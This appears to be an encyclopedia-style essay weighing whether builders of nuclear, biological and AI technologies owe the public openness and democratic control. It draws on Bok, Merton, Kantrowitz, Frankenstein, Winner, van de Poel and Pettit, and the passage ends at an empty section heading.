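# Whether builders of powerful technologies owe the public openness and democratic oversight

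## What openness and public oversight mean

Some scientists, engineers and companies build things that can harm or transform the lives of people who had no part in the decision to build them. Nuclear weapons, altered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are standard examples. Philosophers, sociologists and the builders have long disagreed about what builders owe the public. One proposed duty is openness, which means letting outsiders learn what someone is building, how, and with what results. Another is to accept public oversight, which means that citizens or their representatives have the power to examine, change or stop the work.

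A builder can owe the public openness or oversight without owing both. A mathematician who posts every result online is completely open, but nobody oversees her in this sense. A weapons laboratory can be overseen without being open, if a parliamentary committee reviews its experiments behind closed doors and can cut off its funding. Showing that the mathematician should publish therefore doesn't show that a parliament should be able to stop her work.

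Secrecy is the deliberate keeping of information from people who would want or need it. In a passage that Lee quotes in *Bok*, the philosopher Sissela Bok says that keeping a secret from someone means intentionally blocking information from reaching that person. A firm that never ran a safety test therefore has no results to keep secret, although the public knows no more than if the firm had hidden them. Bok also held that secrets, unlike lies, do not always need a justification. If she is right, the case for openness needs a premise beyond the fact that a laboratory is hiding something, most obviously that the hidden work puts other people at risk.

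Isolated research is work cut off from outside critics, whether or not it is formally secret. A team can isolate itself by hiring only people who already agree with it and ignoring everyone else.

### What a builder might disclose, and to whom

A laboratory that is altering a flu virus to learn how it spreads could be open in several ways. It could announce the work and its purpose, and publish its methods, down to the individual mutations. It could also release its evidence about the risks, such as animal test results or an estimate of how likely the virus is to escape, and report accidents such as a torn glove or a missing vial.

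The laboratory's neighbors need to know about the project, its risks and its accidents, but have little use for the protocol. Other virologists want the protocol most, as does anyone who hopes to make a weapon. Methods are therefore the usual source of an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Information about risk can also reveal something about method. For example, a report that a particular mutation made the virus more contagious is evidence of danger but also a hint about how to create it. Transparency, in a narrower sense than full openness, is still possible. It means disclosing enough for outsiders to judge the builder's conduct and the risks, without necessarily publishing the technology itself.

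Selling a product to everyone does not make it open either. *States of Secrecy* (Vermeir and Margócsy, 2012), a history of scientific secrecy, gives the example of genetically modified seed, which a buyer may plant but may not study. The producer therefore controls who can gather evidence about the seed even after selling it.

Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. A builder might disclose information to its peers, a regulator, a legislature or everyone. Peers can find mistakes. A regulator can compare laboratories and order repairs, and a legislature can change the rules for all of them. Disclosure to everyone informs the people at risk, but also anyone who would misuse the information.

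The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM 2018), a professional society, published a fictional case about this choice. A medical researcher named Quinn builds a tool that links anonymous genetic tests, clinical diagnoses and social media posts. Quinn finds a bug, suspects there are others, and proposes to release the source code so that outsiders can check it. But the same code might help someone work out who the patients are. The ACM advises Quinn to consult the ethics board first, while bearing in mind that its members may lack the expertise to see the danger, and to consider giving the code only to people who ask for it and accept restrictions. Quinn would then be sharing the code with peers rather than the public, and would still get much of the benefit of outside checking.

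Even committed supporters of openness do not agree on what it covers. For *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, Levin, Leonelli and colleagues (2016) interviewed 22 senior British researchers in systems biology, synthetic biology and bioinformatics, most of them for about two hours. They deliberately chose people with a public record of involvement in open science. Seven themes emerged, none of them dominant, and researchers in the same field associated openness with different issues. Several defined it by what it is not, such as "hiding" or "closing up". They valued early release of data but worried that another group would publish their findings first. The sample is too small and selective to show what scientists in general think, but it does show that an instruction to "be open" is incomplete unless it specifies what should be open, to whom and when.

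Timing matters for another reason when the work is dangerous. Outsiders need to hear about a project before it starts if they are to object to it rather than only assign blame afterwards.

*Openness versus secrecy?*, an essay on the history of science, argues that openness and secrecy often interlock and may even reinforce each other. For example, Vermeir and Margócsy describe researchers funded by venture capital who present striking results at conferences but withhold the data behind them.

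### Who controls the work

Under professional self-regulation, the members of a profession write their own standards and discipline each other. In *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, the philosopher Caroline Whitbeck explains that this rests on the claim that people outside a profession cannot judge the quality of its work. She writes that she could watch a surgeon operate, and even guide the surgeon's hand, and still not know what to do. She grants that outside regulation is sometimes necessary but calls it a poor substitute for professionals who deserve trust.

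Self-regulation is weak because its sanctions are limited. Anyone who suspects a member of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) of breaking its code complains to the ACM itself, normally within 180 days. The ACM can conclude that the conduct is inconsistent with membership, but it cannot close a laboratory, and its code does not bind non-members.

An expert agency consists of technically trained officials who act under a statute, like those who license medicines or aircraft. They can usually demand documents and refuse permission. An elected legislature can go further by banning a technology, withdrawing public money or creating the agency itself, though few of its members will understand the technical details. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate, and recommend or decide. Whitbeck describes a related proposal by the engineering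 ethicists Michael Martin and Roland Schinzinger, in which "proxy groups" of people similar to those a new technology would affect weigh its harms and benefits.

These arrangements differ in who can examine the work, who can change it and who can stop it. An independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a developer's systems or investigates its conduct, often has only the power to examine. Accountability also requires the builder to explain its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. Whitbeck points out that calling a person accountable in this sense specifies only who will judge the conduct, not what the conduct should be. A chief executive, for example, is accountable to a board that may care only about profit.

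In confidential oversight, an authorised body examines material that the public does not see. This counts as public oversight if the body acts for citizens or their representatives and can change or stop the work. An arrangement in which the builder chooses its own examiners and can ignore them is closer to consulting than to public oversight.

### Bacon's scholars and Merton's scientists

Francis Bacon's story *New Atlantis*, published in 1627 and apparently written in 1624, describes a research institute called Salomon's House on an unknown island. Its fellows make new metals, engines of war, boats that travel under water and new kinds of animals. They meet to decide which inventions to publish and swear an oath to conceal the rest. Even the government has no right to know these secrets. One of the institute's Fathers explains that "some of those we do reveal sometimes to the state and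 some not".

The fellows visit the main cities to announce useful inventions, warn of plagues, storms and earthquakes, and advise people what to do about them. The institute punishes any fellow who makes a natural effect look more marvellous than it is. The islanders therefore get honest warnings and good products, but have no say in what the fellows build or hide. Twelve fellows also sail abroad, posing as men of other nations, to collect foreign books and experiments. Foreigners learn nothing of the institute's own work, so they cannot criticise it. Vermeir and Margócsy note that Bacon nonetheless figures in the founding myths of science as a herald of openness.

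Three centuries later, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite rule among scientists in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He argued that scientific findings belong to the community because they come from collaboration within and across generations. A discoverer can claim only recognition and esteem. Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of this norm. His example of a violator was Henry Cavendish, the English chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish gained nothing by this and may only have been modest, but Merton quoted the novelist Aldous Huxley's verdict that such a man is "selfish and anti-social".

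Merton's community, however, consists mostly of scientists. He faults Cavendish for keeping his results from the "scientific fraternity", and he argues that researchers stay honest because they are accountable to fellow experts. He doubted that lay people could tell real scientific authority from a fake. One of his footnotes goes further, citing the French scientist Réaumur, who published what others thought should stay secret and asked whether discoveries are so fully ours that the public has no right to them. But the essay doesn't give the public any power to stop research. Merton was writing with Nazi Germany in mind, and *Merton Redux*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that he wanted to protect the autonomy of science inside a democracy whose checks and balances would keep any one power from controlling the rest.

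*Suppressing Research Data* objects that Merton gave no evidence that scientists followed this rule, and cites Ian Mitroff's empirical study of scientists in the 1970s, which found that secrecy described their behaviour about as well as sharing. Many of Merton's contemporaries accepted secrecy for the atomic bomb and expected it to end with the war. According to a survey that Vermeir and Margócsy cite, the share of scientists who felt safe discussing their current work with others fell from 50% in 1966 to 26% in 1998. None of this refutes the norm, because people can break a rule that binds them. Merton's reason for the norm limits it more seriously. He derived the duty to publish from the goal of extending knowledge, and a duty with that basis may give way, or become a duty not to publish, when the knowledge is dangerous.

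### Whose duty, and what kind

Merton also notes that the law can permit secrecy that his norm condemns. In the 1897 patent case *U.S. v. American Bell Telephone Co.*, the court called an invention the inventor's absolute property and added that he "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public." A moral duty of openness may therefore exist where no legal duty does, and showing that a company complied with the law does not settle whether it met that moral duty.

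Law can also override a profession's own rules. The National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States once forbade its members to compete for work on price. A federal court made the society withdraw the rule because antitrust law protected engineers' right to quote prices to clients.

Professional codes come closest to an agreed statement of what individual builders owe. The NSPE code requires engineers to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. They must also keep their clients' and employers' information confidential unless the law or the code authorises or requires disclosure. Engineers who are overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Members of the IEEE, an international society for electrical and electronics engineers, promise to disclose promptly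 anything that might endanger the public or the environment, and not to retaliate against people who report violations. Members of the ACM, a computing society, must report signs of risk and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, though the society warns that careless reports can also do harm. They may disclose confidential information that is evidence of wrongdoing, but only to the "appropriate authorities".

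Whitbeck reads codes of this kind as ranking public safety above confidentiality. That seems right, but the resulting duty is narrow, and it covers evidence of danger far more clearly than it covers methods. Under the NSPE and ACM codes, an engineer with a warning goes first to an employer or an authority, and none of the three codes gives the public a vote on whether a project should go ahead.

The codes are also addressed to individuals. The NSPE states that its code applies to "real persons" whatever the form of the business they work in, so engineers are still bound by it when they work for a company. Whitbeck, following the philosopher John Ladd, separates the official responsibilities of a job, which pass entirely to the next holder, from moral responsibilities, which do not. Even if a job description required unethical conduct, the person in the job would still have to draw attention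 to a safety problem. But an engineer who reports the danger and resigns may have done everything the code requires while the firm carries on as before. The ACM partly addresses this by giving leaders extra duties, including making the public good the central concern of the work. A duty that binds the organisation itself has to come from law or from a moral argument about what powerful organisations owe the people they affect.

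### Four views

People who argue about openness and public oversight fall roughly into four camps, and some belong to more than one. Opponents of secret work fear what secrecy does to those who practise it. Bok, quoted by Kirkus Reviews in 1982, granted that secret practices guard intimacy and creativity, but wrote that they "tend to spread and invite abuse". Advocates of public control are concerned about the people who bear the risk and had no say. Defenders of researchers' freedom, such as the chemist Michael Polanyi, trust scientists to judge one another's work and distrust outside direction. A fourth camp thinks some knowledge is too dangerous to publish and would have an authorised body inspect the work in private.

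| View | Must the work be open, and to whom? | Must the public or its agents be able to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Against secret work | Yes, to outside critics at the least, and to everyone where the risks fall on everyone | Not necessarily. Criticism is the main safeguard, and a power to stop the work needs a separate argument |
| For public control | Yes, to citizens and their representatives, as far as they need it to decide. Some methods may stay closed | Yes, through elected government, an agency that answers to it, or a citizens' assembly with real power |
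| For the freedom of researchers | Yes, to fellow researchers, as a norm of the profession | No. Peers judge the research, and the public should not direct it |
| For secrecy under confidential oversight | Not to everyone. The authorised body must see what it needs | Yes, through that body, acting on the public's behalf |

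## The case against working in secret and in isolation

Opponents of secret work object mainly that secrecy harms the work and the people who do it. This objection doesn't depend on outsiders having a right to know anything. They argue that outsiders can't correct work they can't see, that builders who isolate themselves lose sight of consequences, and that secrecy protects incompetence and abuse and then spreads.

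Sissela Bok only partly supports the case against secrecy. In a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes, she wrote that secrecy "both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice", and she doubted that any single criterion could separate good secrets from bad ones. But she mostly defends secrecy for individuals. In extracts that Lee reproduces, she argues that some control over secrecy protects a person's identity, plans, actions and property, and that people with no such control could not stay sane or free. A laboratory also has plans and property, but an experiment that could infect people nearby is not a personal matter.

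Bok also presumes equality, so any control over secrecy that is legitimate for some people is legitimate for all unless special considerations apply. This is a problem for a company that defends its secrecy by saying it is careful, because it must accept the same defence from an equally confident rival. Bok discusses secrecy in science in a separate article, *Secrecy and Openness in Science* (1982).

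### Hidden work escapes correction

In *The Weapon of Openness*, Arthur Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor and former chairman of an industrial research laboratory, explained why mistakes in secret projects go uncorrected. He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". His title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz granted that publishing also helps adversaries, but argued that an open society gains more than it gives away. He was writing about military technology during a long peacetime rivalry, and he thought some secrets, such as the positions of submarines, were fully justified.

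Kantrowitz borrowed his account of progress from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trial and the elimination of error. An unexpected idea can't be tried unless somebody listens to it. According to Kantrowitz, new ideas almost never win inside a hierarchy, so an inventor usually has to convince people outside it first, which secrecy makes much harder.

On eliminating error, he distinguished ordinary errors from cherished ones. People can fix an ordinary error, such as a wrongly calibrated gauge, without embarrassing anyone powerful. A cherished error, perhaps the director's favourite reactor design, is one that powerful people want to keep for prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute almost always becomes a political fight conducted in scientific language, and the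 stronger side wins.

If this is right, secrecy does the least damage to routine work and the most to work on new and powerful technologies. Kantrowitz accepted that planning can be enough for a project when the intended advance is small and needs little new knowledge. Large advances depend on research and invention, where the loss of outside criticism matters most.

Kantrowitz found some support in a dispute over cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research on codes, partly because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that this seemed to imply that those countries' best secret efforts would miss techniques a handful of mathematicians could find in the open, and he asked why the same wouldn't be true of the NSA. The argument is clever but not strong, because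 the NSA could have raised the same objection even if it had already found the techniques itself. It probably did know about differential cryptanalysis, an important method of attacking codes, years before academics published it.

Kantrowitz proposed a modest remedy that left room for a good deal of secrecy about the technology itself. He wanted small, unclassified academic programmes, "uncoupled" from the secret ones, whose members would study the same problems without seeing any secrets. His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The shield would fail if an attacker could launch many decoys that the defenders could not tell from warheads. Kantrowitz wanted to keep the decoy designs secret but open up the basic science of telling decoys from warheads, so that outsiders could judge whether the shield was likely to work.

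### Isolated builders lose sight of consequences

A team can get every calculation right and still build something it shouldn't. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Bitter Aftertaste of “Technical Sweetness”*, blames the attraction of the problem itself. Scientists and engineers call a solution technically sweet when all its pieces fit together beautifully. The phrase is associated with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Physics Today's *The lessons of Frankenstein* quotes his remark that people who see such a solution build it and "argue about what to do about it only after" they succeed. Douglas thinks this attraction can hide from researchers what is obvious to people with more distance, and builders who work in isolation have no such people nearby to point it out.

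She illustrates the point with Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818). Victor Frankenstein, a student, discovers how to give life to dead matter and tells none of his colleagues or teachers. While he assembles a creature from parts of corpses, he cuts off contact with his family and friends. When the creature wakes, he runs away, and then hides its existence too.

A confidant could have changed the outcome at several points. Before the creature wakes, Victor half suspects that his reluctance to share the work reflects more than caution about an unconfirmed result. If Victor had told one of his professors, the professor might have asked what he planned to do with a living creature. His friend Henry Clerval arrives the morning after it wakes, when it has not yet hurt anyone, and could have helped find and look after it, but Victor says nothing. The creature later kills Victor's young brother,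 and a court condemns a servant, Justine, for the murder. Victor is sure she is innocent but stays silent because he expects people to think him mad, and she is executed.

Victor's last chance to confide in someone comes after the creature threatens to be with him on his wedding night. He assumes that it means to kill him. He tells his fiancée, Elizabeth, that he has a dreadful secret and will explain it the day after the wedding, but the creature murders her on their wedding night. Anyone who knew the whole story might have guessed that it would attack her, because Victor had recently destroyed the mate he was making for it. Because he kept the story secret, no one could correct this ordinary mistake, which a listener could have caught without scientific training.

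Victor also keeps one secret that seems wise. When he finally tells his story to Walton, an Arctic explorer, he refuses to reveal how he gave the creature life. Walton needs to hear about the danger and has no good use for the method.

The novel illustrates the argument but cannot serve as evidence for it, because Shelley decided what every character would do. She could have written a Clerval who urged Victor on. Readers also disagree about what Victor did wrong. In a chapter described in Physics Today, the biologist Kevin Esvelt faults him for seeing the glory of being first without considering the consequences. According to a review in Lawfare, Victor's fault in the 1818 edition is that he refuses to care for the creature he made, while the heavily revised 1831 edition is a more conventional warning against pride. Victor's own moral, which Nordmann quotes in *Victor Frankenstein’s Technoscientific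 Dream of Reason*, is that a study that tends to weaken your affections is "certainly unlawful", but that rule would also condemn a lot of harmless academic work.

A harder objection to this part of the case is that technical sweetness, the attraction of a problem, also affects people who work in the open. Douglas observes in her essay that scientists often balk when their work is labelled as potentially dangerous "dual-use" research, because this attraction makes it hard for them to take the downsides seriously. Many of these scientists work at ordinary universities and publish their results. Secrecy therefore can't be the cause of technical sweetness, and at most isolation removes one of the remedies for it.

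There is some evidence on how secrecy affects workers, though it bears only indirectly on their judgement. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a group of studies on keeping an organisation's secrets, one of which used more than 8,000 survey responses from federal employees. Keeping such secrets increased both stress and the sense that the work was meaningful, and had no overall association with job satisfaction. The studies measured well-being and do not show that secret-keepers overlook consequences. But people who find a project more meaningful because it is secret may also be slower to question it.

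### Secrecy shelters incompetence and abuse

In 1982 President Reagan signed an executive order that tightened the rules on government secrets. One section forbade officials to classify information to conceal crimes, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Kantrowitz read the list as a summary of what officials actually use secrecy for. He thought the ban had little chance of working because it relied on criminal or inefficient people not to hide what they had done.

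Kantrowitz's explanation of how the abuse spreads is the most original part of his essay. People copy it when they see that it works and goes unpunished. As more people join in, the rule becomes harder to enforce, which makes the abuse safer and attracts still more of them. Secrecy also changes incentives. Academic scientists get ahead by publishing, which encourages independent thinking, but people in a secret organisation get ahead by pleasing their superiors, and access to deeper secrets becomes a mark of status. The insiders who decide whether to keep something secret may therefore lose power if they release it. Bok also warns that secret practices tend to spread and invite abuse, but Kantrowitz explains more of how this happens.

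Because this kind of corruption takes time to spread, Kantrowitz allowed an exception for emergencies. A new organisation, such as those the United States created for scientific work at the start of the Second World War, recruits people who are used to open science and may not tolerate abuse, so secrecy can be an effective tactic for a short time. He was convinced the war would have gone quite differently if the country had entered it with a mature system of secrecy.

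This exception makes the theory harder to refute, because it can explain away the success of any young secret project. The theory does predict that secret organisations get worse as they age, which can be tested, but Kantrowitz didn't compare old ones with new ones or cite anyone who had. Some intelligence agencies and defence contractors have done secret technical work for decades without obviously collapsing, although secrecy would make a decline hard to see. He admitted that researchers, including himself, start with a strong bias towards openness.

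Private companies are another difficulty, since many of them develop good products in secret. Kantrowitz worried mainly about operations that face neither public scrutiny nor a free market, so he could reply that customers eventually punish a company for its mistakes. That reply works for a bad telephone but much less well for an escaped virus, whose victims were never the company's customers.

### Secrets with good reasons behind them

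In *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2005), the ethicist David Resnik calls openness one of the most important principles of inquiry, but grants that scientists have many good reasons to keep secrets. They may want to protect their priority, credit or intellectual property, the privacy of the people they study, or national security.

Much of this secrecy is temporary. In *Some recent challenges to openness and freedom in scientific publication*, Resnik argues that researchers may withhold data before publication, because the data may be wrong or a rival might take the credit, but should normally share it afterward. He cites cold fusion as a warning against premature disclosure. Before any peer review, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference that they had produced fusion at room temperature, and they described their methods incompletely. Other scientists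 rushed to replicate the result and failed.

An opponent of secrecy could also cite the cold fusion story. Outsiders exposed the failure, and a full account of the methods would have made that easier. Pons and Fleischmann went to the public too early, without giving competent critics enough information. Temporary secrecy is also harder to defend when the experiment itself is dangerous, because the harm may occur before the paper is published.

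Resnik's defence of trade secrets conflicts more directly with the case for openness. He would forbid universities to sign contracts that let a sponsor block publication, but would allow private companies to impose them on their own employees. Nancy Olivieri's case involved university research. She was testing a drug for the blood disorder thalassaemia at the University of Toronto and its hospital when she found that iron in many patients' livers was reaching dangerous levels. The sponsor, Apotex, tried to stop her from reporting this to the hospital's ethics board, and threatened to sue if she told patients, regulators or other scientists.

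In the 1980s, Victor DeNobel and Paul Mele found, while doing research for the tobacco company Philip Morris, that nicotine is highly addictive. The company made them withdraw a paper, dismissed them and closed their laboratory. Resnik cites this case as an example of the suppression of research by industry, which he regards as a serious threat to the search for truth. But he thinks it would be unwise to outlaw the contracts that make such suppression possible, because businesses need trade secrets and might do less research without them.

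The line Resnik draws is hard to defend if the concern is danger to other people. Smokers faced the same risk whether the scientists worked on a campus or in a company laboratory. The need for trade secrets justifies hiding a cigarette's recipe, but it is a poor reason to hide evidence that cigarettes are addictive. His worry about incentives is more convincing, because a company that must publish whatever dangers it finds may decide not to look for them. A duty to disclose results therefore has to come with a duty to run the tests.

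The philosopher Jeroen de Ridder asks instead whether secrecy can be justified by what it contributes to knowledge. He concludes that some secrecy can be, especially when it comes from moral concerns that everyone shares, but that secrecy serving special interests, often commercial ones, cannot. Protecting patients' identities seems to be one such shared concern. De Ridder and Resnik may both be right about trade secrets, since a practice that contributes nothing to knowledge can still be one the law should allow.

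Christian Munthe and Stellan Welin found that the usual arguments for scientific openness are weaker than people generally believe and leave plenty of room for exceptions, depending on who holds the information, who would benefit and what kind of information it is. But they also found that these exceptions justify only some of what scientists actually withhold, and that there may still be good reason to teach and enforce the ideal of openness.

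That position makes openness the default, with exceptions only when people can give a good reason. *Working with Research Integrity*, a 2018 statement, takes this approach to publicly funded work. It accepts that there are legitimate reasons to restrict access, but expects organisations to justify confidentiality explicitly.

A presumption of openness can still fail in practice. *“Open science” meets commercial realities*, a study of synthetic biologists in Australia, describes "sharing by not sharing", in which researchers keep up the appearance of openness without really sharing. When researchers withhold work in this way, critics can't correct its mistakes.

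### Critics inside a secret project

People on a large secret project are much less isolated than Victor Frankenstein, who worked alone. Los Alamos had more than 6,000 people by the end of the war, including past and future Nobel laureates, and they could argue with one another. Insiders also know facts that outside critics lack. This is a good reply to the concern about ordinary errors, and it may explain much of what secret projects get right.

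Insiders may hesitate to point out an error that a colleague cherishes, because that colleague may decide on promotions. They also tend to share the project's goal, and may have joined because of it. Even a project full of brilliant critics can prevent them from hearing a particular criticism. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from Los Alamos in December 1944, after learning that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, he had orders not to discuss his reasons with the other scientists.

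A secret project could do better by showing its real data to experts whom its leaders can't dismiss and who may take objections to someone else. These experts might come from a rival laboratory with security clearance. Their review would answer most of Kantrowitz's complaint about error and some of his complaint about abuse, as long as they did not become insiders themselves. It would do less about technical sweetness, since rival weapons designers could correct each other's physics while sharing the same enthusiasm, so the review would also need to include someone who does not find the problem sweet.

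The arguments support a presumption that builders should show their work to competent critics who do not depend on them. People who are good at seeing consequences must count as competent, even if they are not specialists in the technology.

### Does the public have a claim?

Builders can owe the public something without having to show it everything. An engineer who designs a bridge owes it to the drivers who will use the bridge to have another engineer check her calculations, but she doesn't have to send the drivers those calculations. Most of the case against secret work supports a duty like hers, because the public benefits from the criticism even if only the critics see the work.

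Philosophers of science have also asked how far such duties extend. *Scientific community* (2017) argues that epistemic responsibility, roughly the duty to support one's claims and answer challenges to them, is a moral duty as well as a useful habit. This raises a problem, because moral duties are supposed to be universal, yet scientists often confine this one to their own communities. Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be open or transparent. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023) defends transparency against him from the standpoint of science journalism. The case against secret work can survive even if John is right, because it recommends openness as a way to reduce mistakes and abuse and to clarify judgement, not as a basic obligation.

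Sometimes, though, only the people at risk can use the information. Olivieri's patients needed to know about the iron in their livers because they were deciding whether to keep taking the drug, and a confidential report to other doctors would not have helped them decide. But this duty to inform rests on the need for consent, which is separate from the need to correct errors, and it requires disclosing the drug's danger but not how to make it.

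The risk of abuse gives the public a somewhat broader claim to openness. A dishonest manager may be able to charm or hire a few expert reviewers, but would find it much harder to win over everyone. Publishing the evidence about risks is therefore a useful safeguard where reviewers might be compromised. It adds less when the reviewers are independent, so the public's claim is weaker in those cases.

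Kantrowitz wanted more than this, since his definition of openness refers to public decisions. He assumed that citizens should decide on matters such as missile defence, and asked what they would need to know. His arguments about error and corruption do not establish that assumption. Someone who would leave such decisions to experts could accept those arguments and still show the work only to other experts.

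## The case for public control over powerful technologies

Advocates of public control try to justify what Kantrowitz only assumed, that such decisions belong to citizens. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some technologies change the conditions of life for people who cannot opt out.
2. Anyone who wields that kind of power needs authorisation from a procedure in which those people share.
3. Nobody can authorise something they do not know about.
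4. So the builders of such technologies owe the public disclosure, and they must also submit to its decisions.

Democratic procedure can be quite indirect. Voters share in the decision about a reactor when they elect a legislature that creates the agency that licenses it. Disclosure usually doesn't need to go beyond transparency.

Most of the disagreement is about whether builders of powerful technologies need permission. Novelists, preachers and economists also change how other people live, and hardly anyone thinks they should ask permission first. Advocates of public control therefore have to explain what is different about some technologies.

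### Technologies that work like laws

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner compared innovations to "legislative acts" because both set up a public order that can last for generations. A society has the most freedom to choose when it first introduces a technology. After that, equipment, investment and habit make the choice very hard to undo.

His best example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s onward. It cut down the plants, shook the fruit loose and saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton. It also cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as production rose. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody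 seems to have planned this, and two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry.

If the state had passed a law closing most of its tomato farms, the growers could have lobbied against it and voted out its sponsors, but they had no such power over the university's engineers. Lawyers for a group of farmworkers eventually sued the university for spending tax money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting their charges "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application."

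Winner's more famous example is weaker evidence than the harvester because it depends on one man's motives. Relying on a biography by Robert Caro, he wrote that the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses and the poor and black passengers who rode them. Later scholars have disputed the story, partly because the parkways excluded buses anyway.

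Winner also separated the decision to build something from later decisions about its design. When engineers added electronic sorters to the harvester, they again changed its effects on wealth and power in California farming, and a single vote at the start would not have covered that change. Adopting a technology can also lead to political changes. Winner thought that widespread use of plutonium as reactor fuel could lead governments to justify background checks, informers and wiretapping as ways to prevent its theft. Citizens who approve the fuel may therefore be approving the policing as well.

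Richard Sclove turned the comparison with law into an explicit argument in *Democracy and Technology* (1995). He reasoned that citizens should share in shaping the basic structure of their society, and therefore the technologies that are part of it. He described the Spanish village of Ibieca, which got running water in the early 1970s. Once families had taps, and later washing machines, they stopped meeting at the fountain and the communal washbasin, and the village lost much of its social life.

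The village's loss was real, but a family hardly seems to need its neighbours' permission to install a tap. Winner and Sclove show that technologies can have effects as large as those of laws, but not that everything with such effects needs the same authorisation as a law. One difference is that the state enforces laws by threatening punishment, whereas a Californian grower who kept picking tomatoes by hand would probably have gone out of business but would not have been punished.

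### Why the people affected should have a say

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel bases the case for public control on consent to risk. He argues that introducing a new technology is a social experiment, because some of its effects appear only once people are using it. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but they find out how often reactors melt down only by running many of them for years. The people living nearby are experimental subjects. Medical researchers need their subjects' informed consent, and it would be odd if engineers could expose a whole town to an unknown risk without asking anyone.

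Applied literally, the medical rule of informed consent would let any resident veto a reactor, so nobody would ever build one. Van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) therefore proposes conditions that a whole society could meet. Builders should inform the people at risk, and democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment. These people should be able to influence how the experiment is set up and when it stops, and to withdraw from it. Builders should also contain hazards, scale up gradually and avoid getting locked into the technology.

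This substitute for consent leaves out people who are outvoted. A woman who votes against the reactor and then has to live beside it has not consented to it. Why should her fellow citizens' approval count for more than that of the company's board?

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power over their choices, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because his treatment depends on the master staying kind. Similarly, people whose safety depends on what a laboratory chooses to do are at its mercy, even if its director is sensible. Laws also restrict people, but citizens who share control of the laws on equal terms, and can contest them, are not at anyone's mercy. If they lose a fair vote about a nearby reactor, they can put the result down to bad luck rather than to somebody else's power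 over them, which they could not do if a company had overruled them.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that the public can question a company's power even when its products work well. Social media gave far more people the means to publish and organise, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Meta, which owns Facebook, created an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions and publishes reasoned opinions, much like a court. According to Abiri, such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot explain why the company should have the power to make them. He uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, for what people accept as rightful. People can be wrong about that, so the moral case for public control still needs an argument like Pettit's.

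Pettit's argument also limits what public control can look like. A government that took over every laboratory could dominate people at least as thoroughly as a company could. Citizens would need courts, a free press and ways to challenge particular decisions, as well as elections.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, is more concerned with the aims of research than with its dangers. Even safe research uses money and talent that could have gone elsewhere. Kitcher has pointed out how little medical research goes to diseases that mostly kill poor people. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he calls science "well-ordered" when its agenda matches what representatives of different outlooks would choose under ideal conditions. They would first learn from experts what each line of research might achieve, then listen to one another's needs and adjust their preferences.

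Kitcher wanted real institutions to produce roughly the research agenda that an ideal discussion would produce, without anyone having to hold that discussion. He opposed having people vote on research, which he called "vulgar democracy", because he thought it would let uninformed preferences set the agenda.

Kitcher's ideal therefore gives the public less than it first appears to. A wise ministry or a lucky billionaire could satisfy it by correctly guessing what informed citizens would want, and nobody would have the power to stop them if they later guessed wrong. Kitcher gives a good reason why research should serve everyone, but van de Poel and Pettit provide much more of the case for a power to stop dangerous work.

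### Control while the work is under way

Winner wanted societies to pay attention early, while they can still choose. But David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people know little about a technology's effects at that stage, and that by the time the effects are clear, the technology has become expensive to change. A public that decides only once, at the beginning, therefore decides before it can know much about the consequences.

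Responsible innovation is an attempt to spread the decision over the whole life of a project. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its four parts in 2013, and the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) summarises them. Anticipation means thinking systematically about possible effects, including unintended ones. Inclusion means bringing the public and affected groups into the discussion. Reflexivity means innovators question their own assumptions and purposes. Responsiveness means they can change course when they learn something new.

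Stilgoe and his colleagues tried this out on a British project about cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The researchers planned a small field test in which a balloon, tethered about a kilometre up, would spray only water. A conventional safety review would probably have passed the test quickly because it was almost harmless. The funders instead asked a panel to consider where the research might lead and what the public thought of it. The panel wanted more work on both questions, and the funders postponed the test. In 2012 the team cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such research and concerns about a patent application.

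The panel had influence because the funders controlled the money. A company that pays for its own research can anticipate, reflect and consult, and then carry on regardless. Responsible innovation becomes public oversight only when outsiders can require the project to respond.

### Technologies that need agreement first

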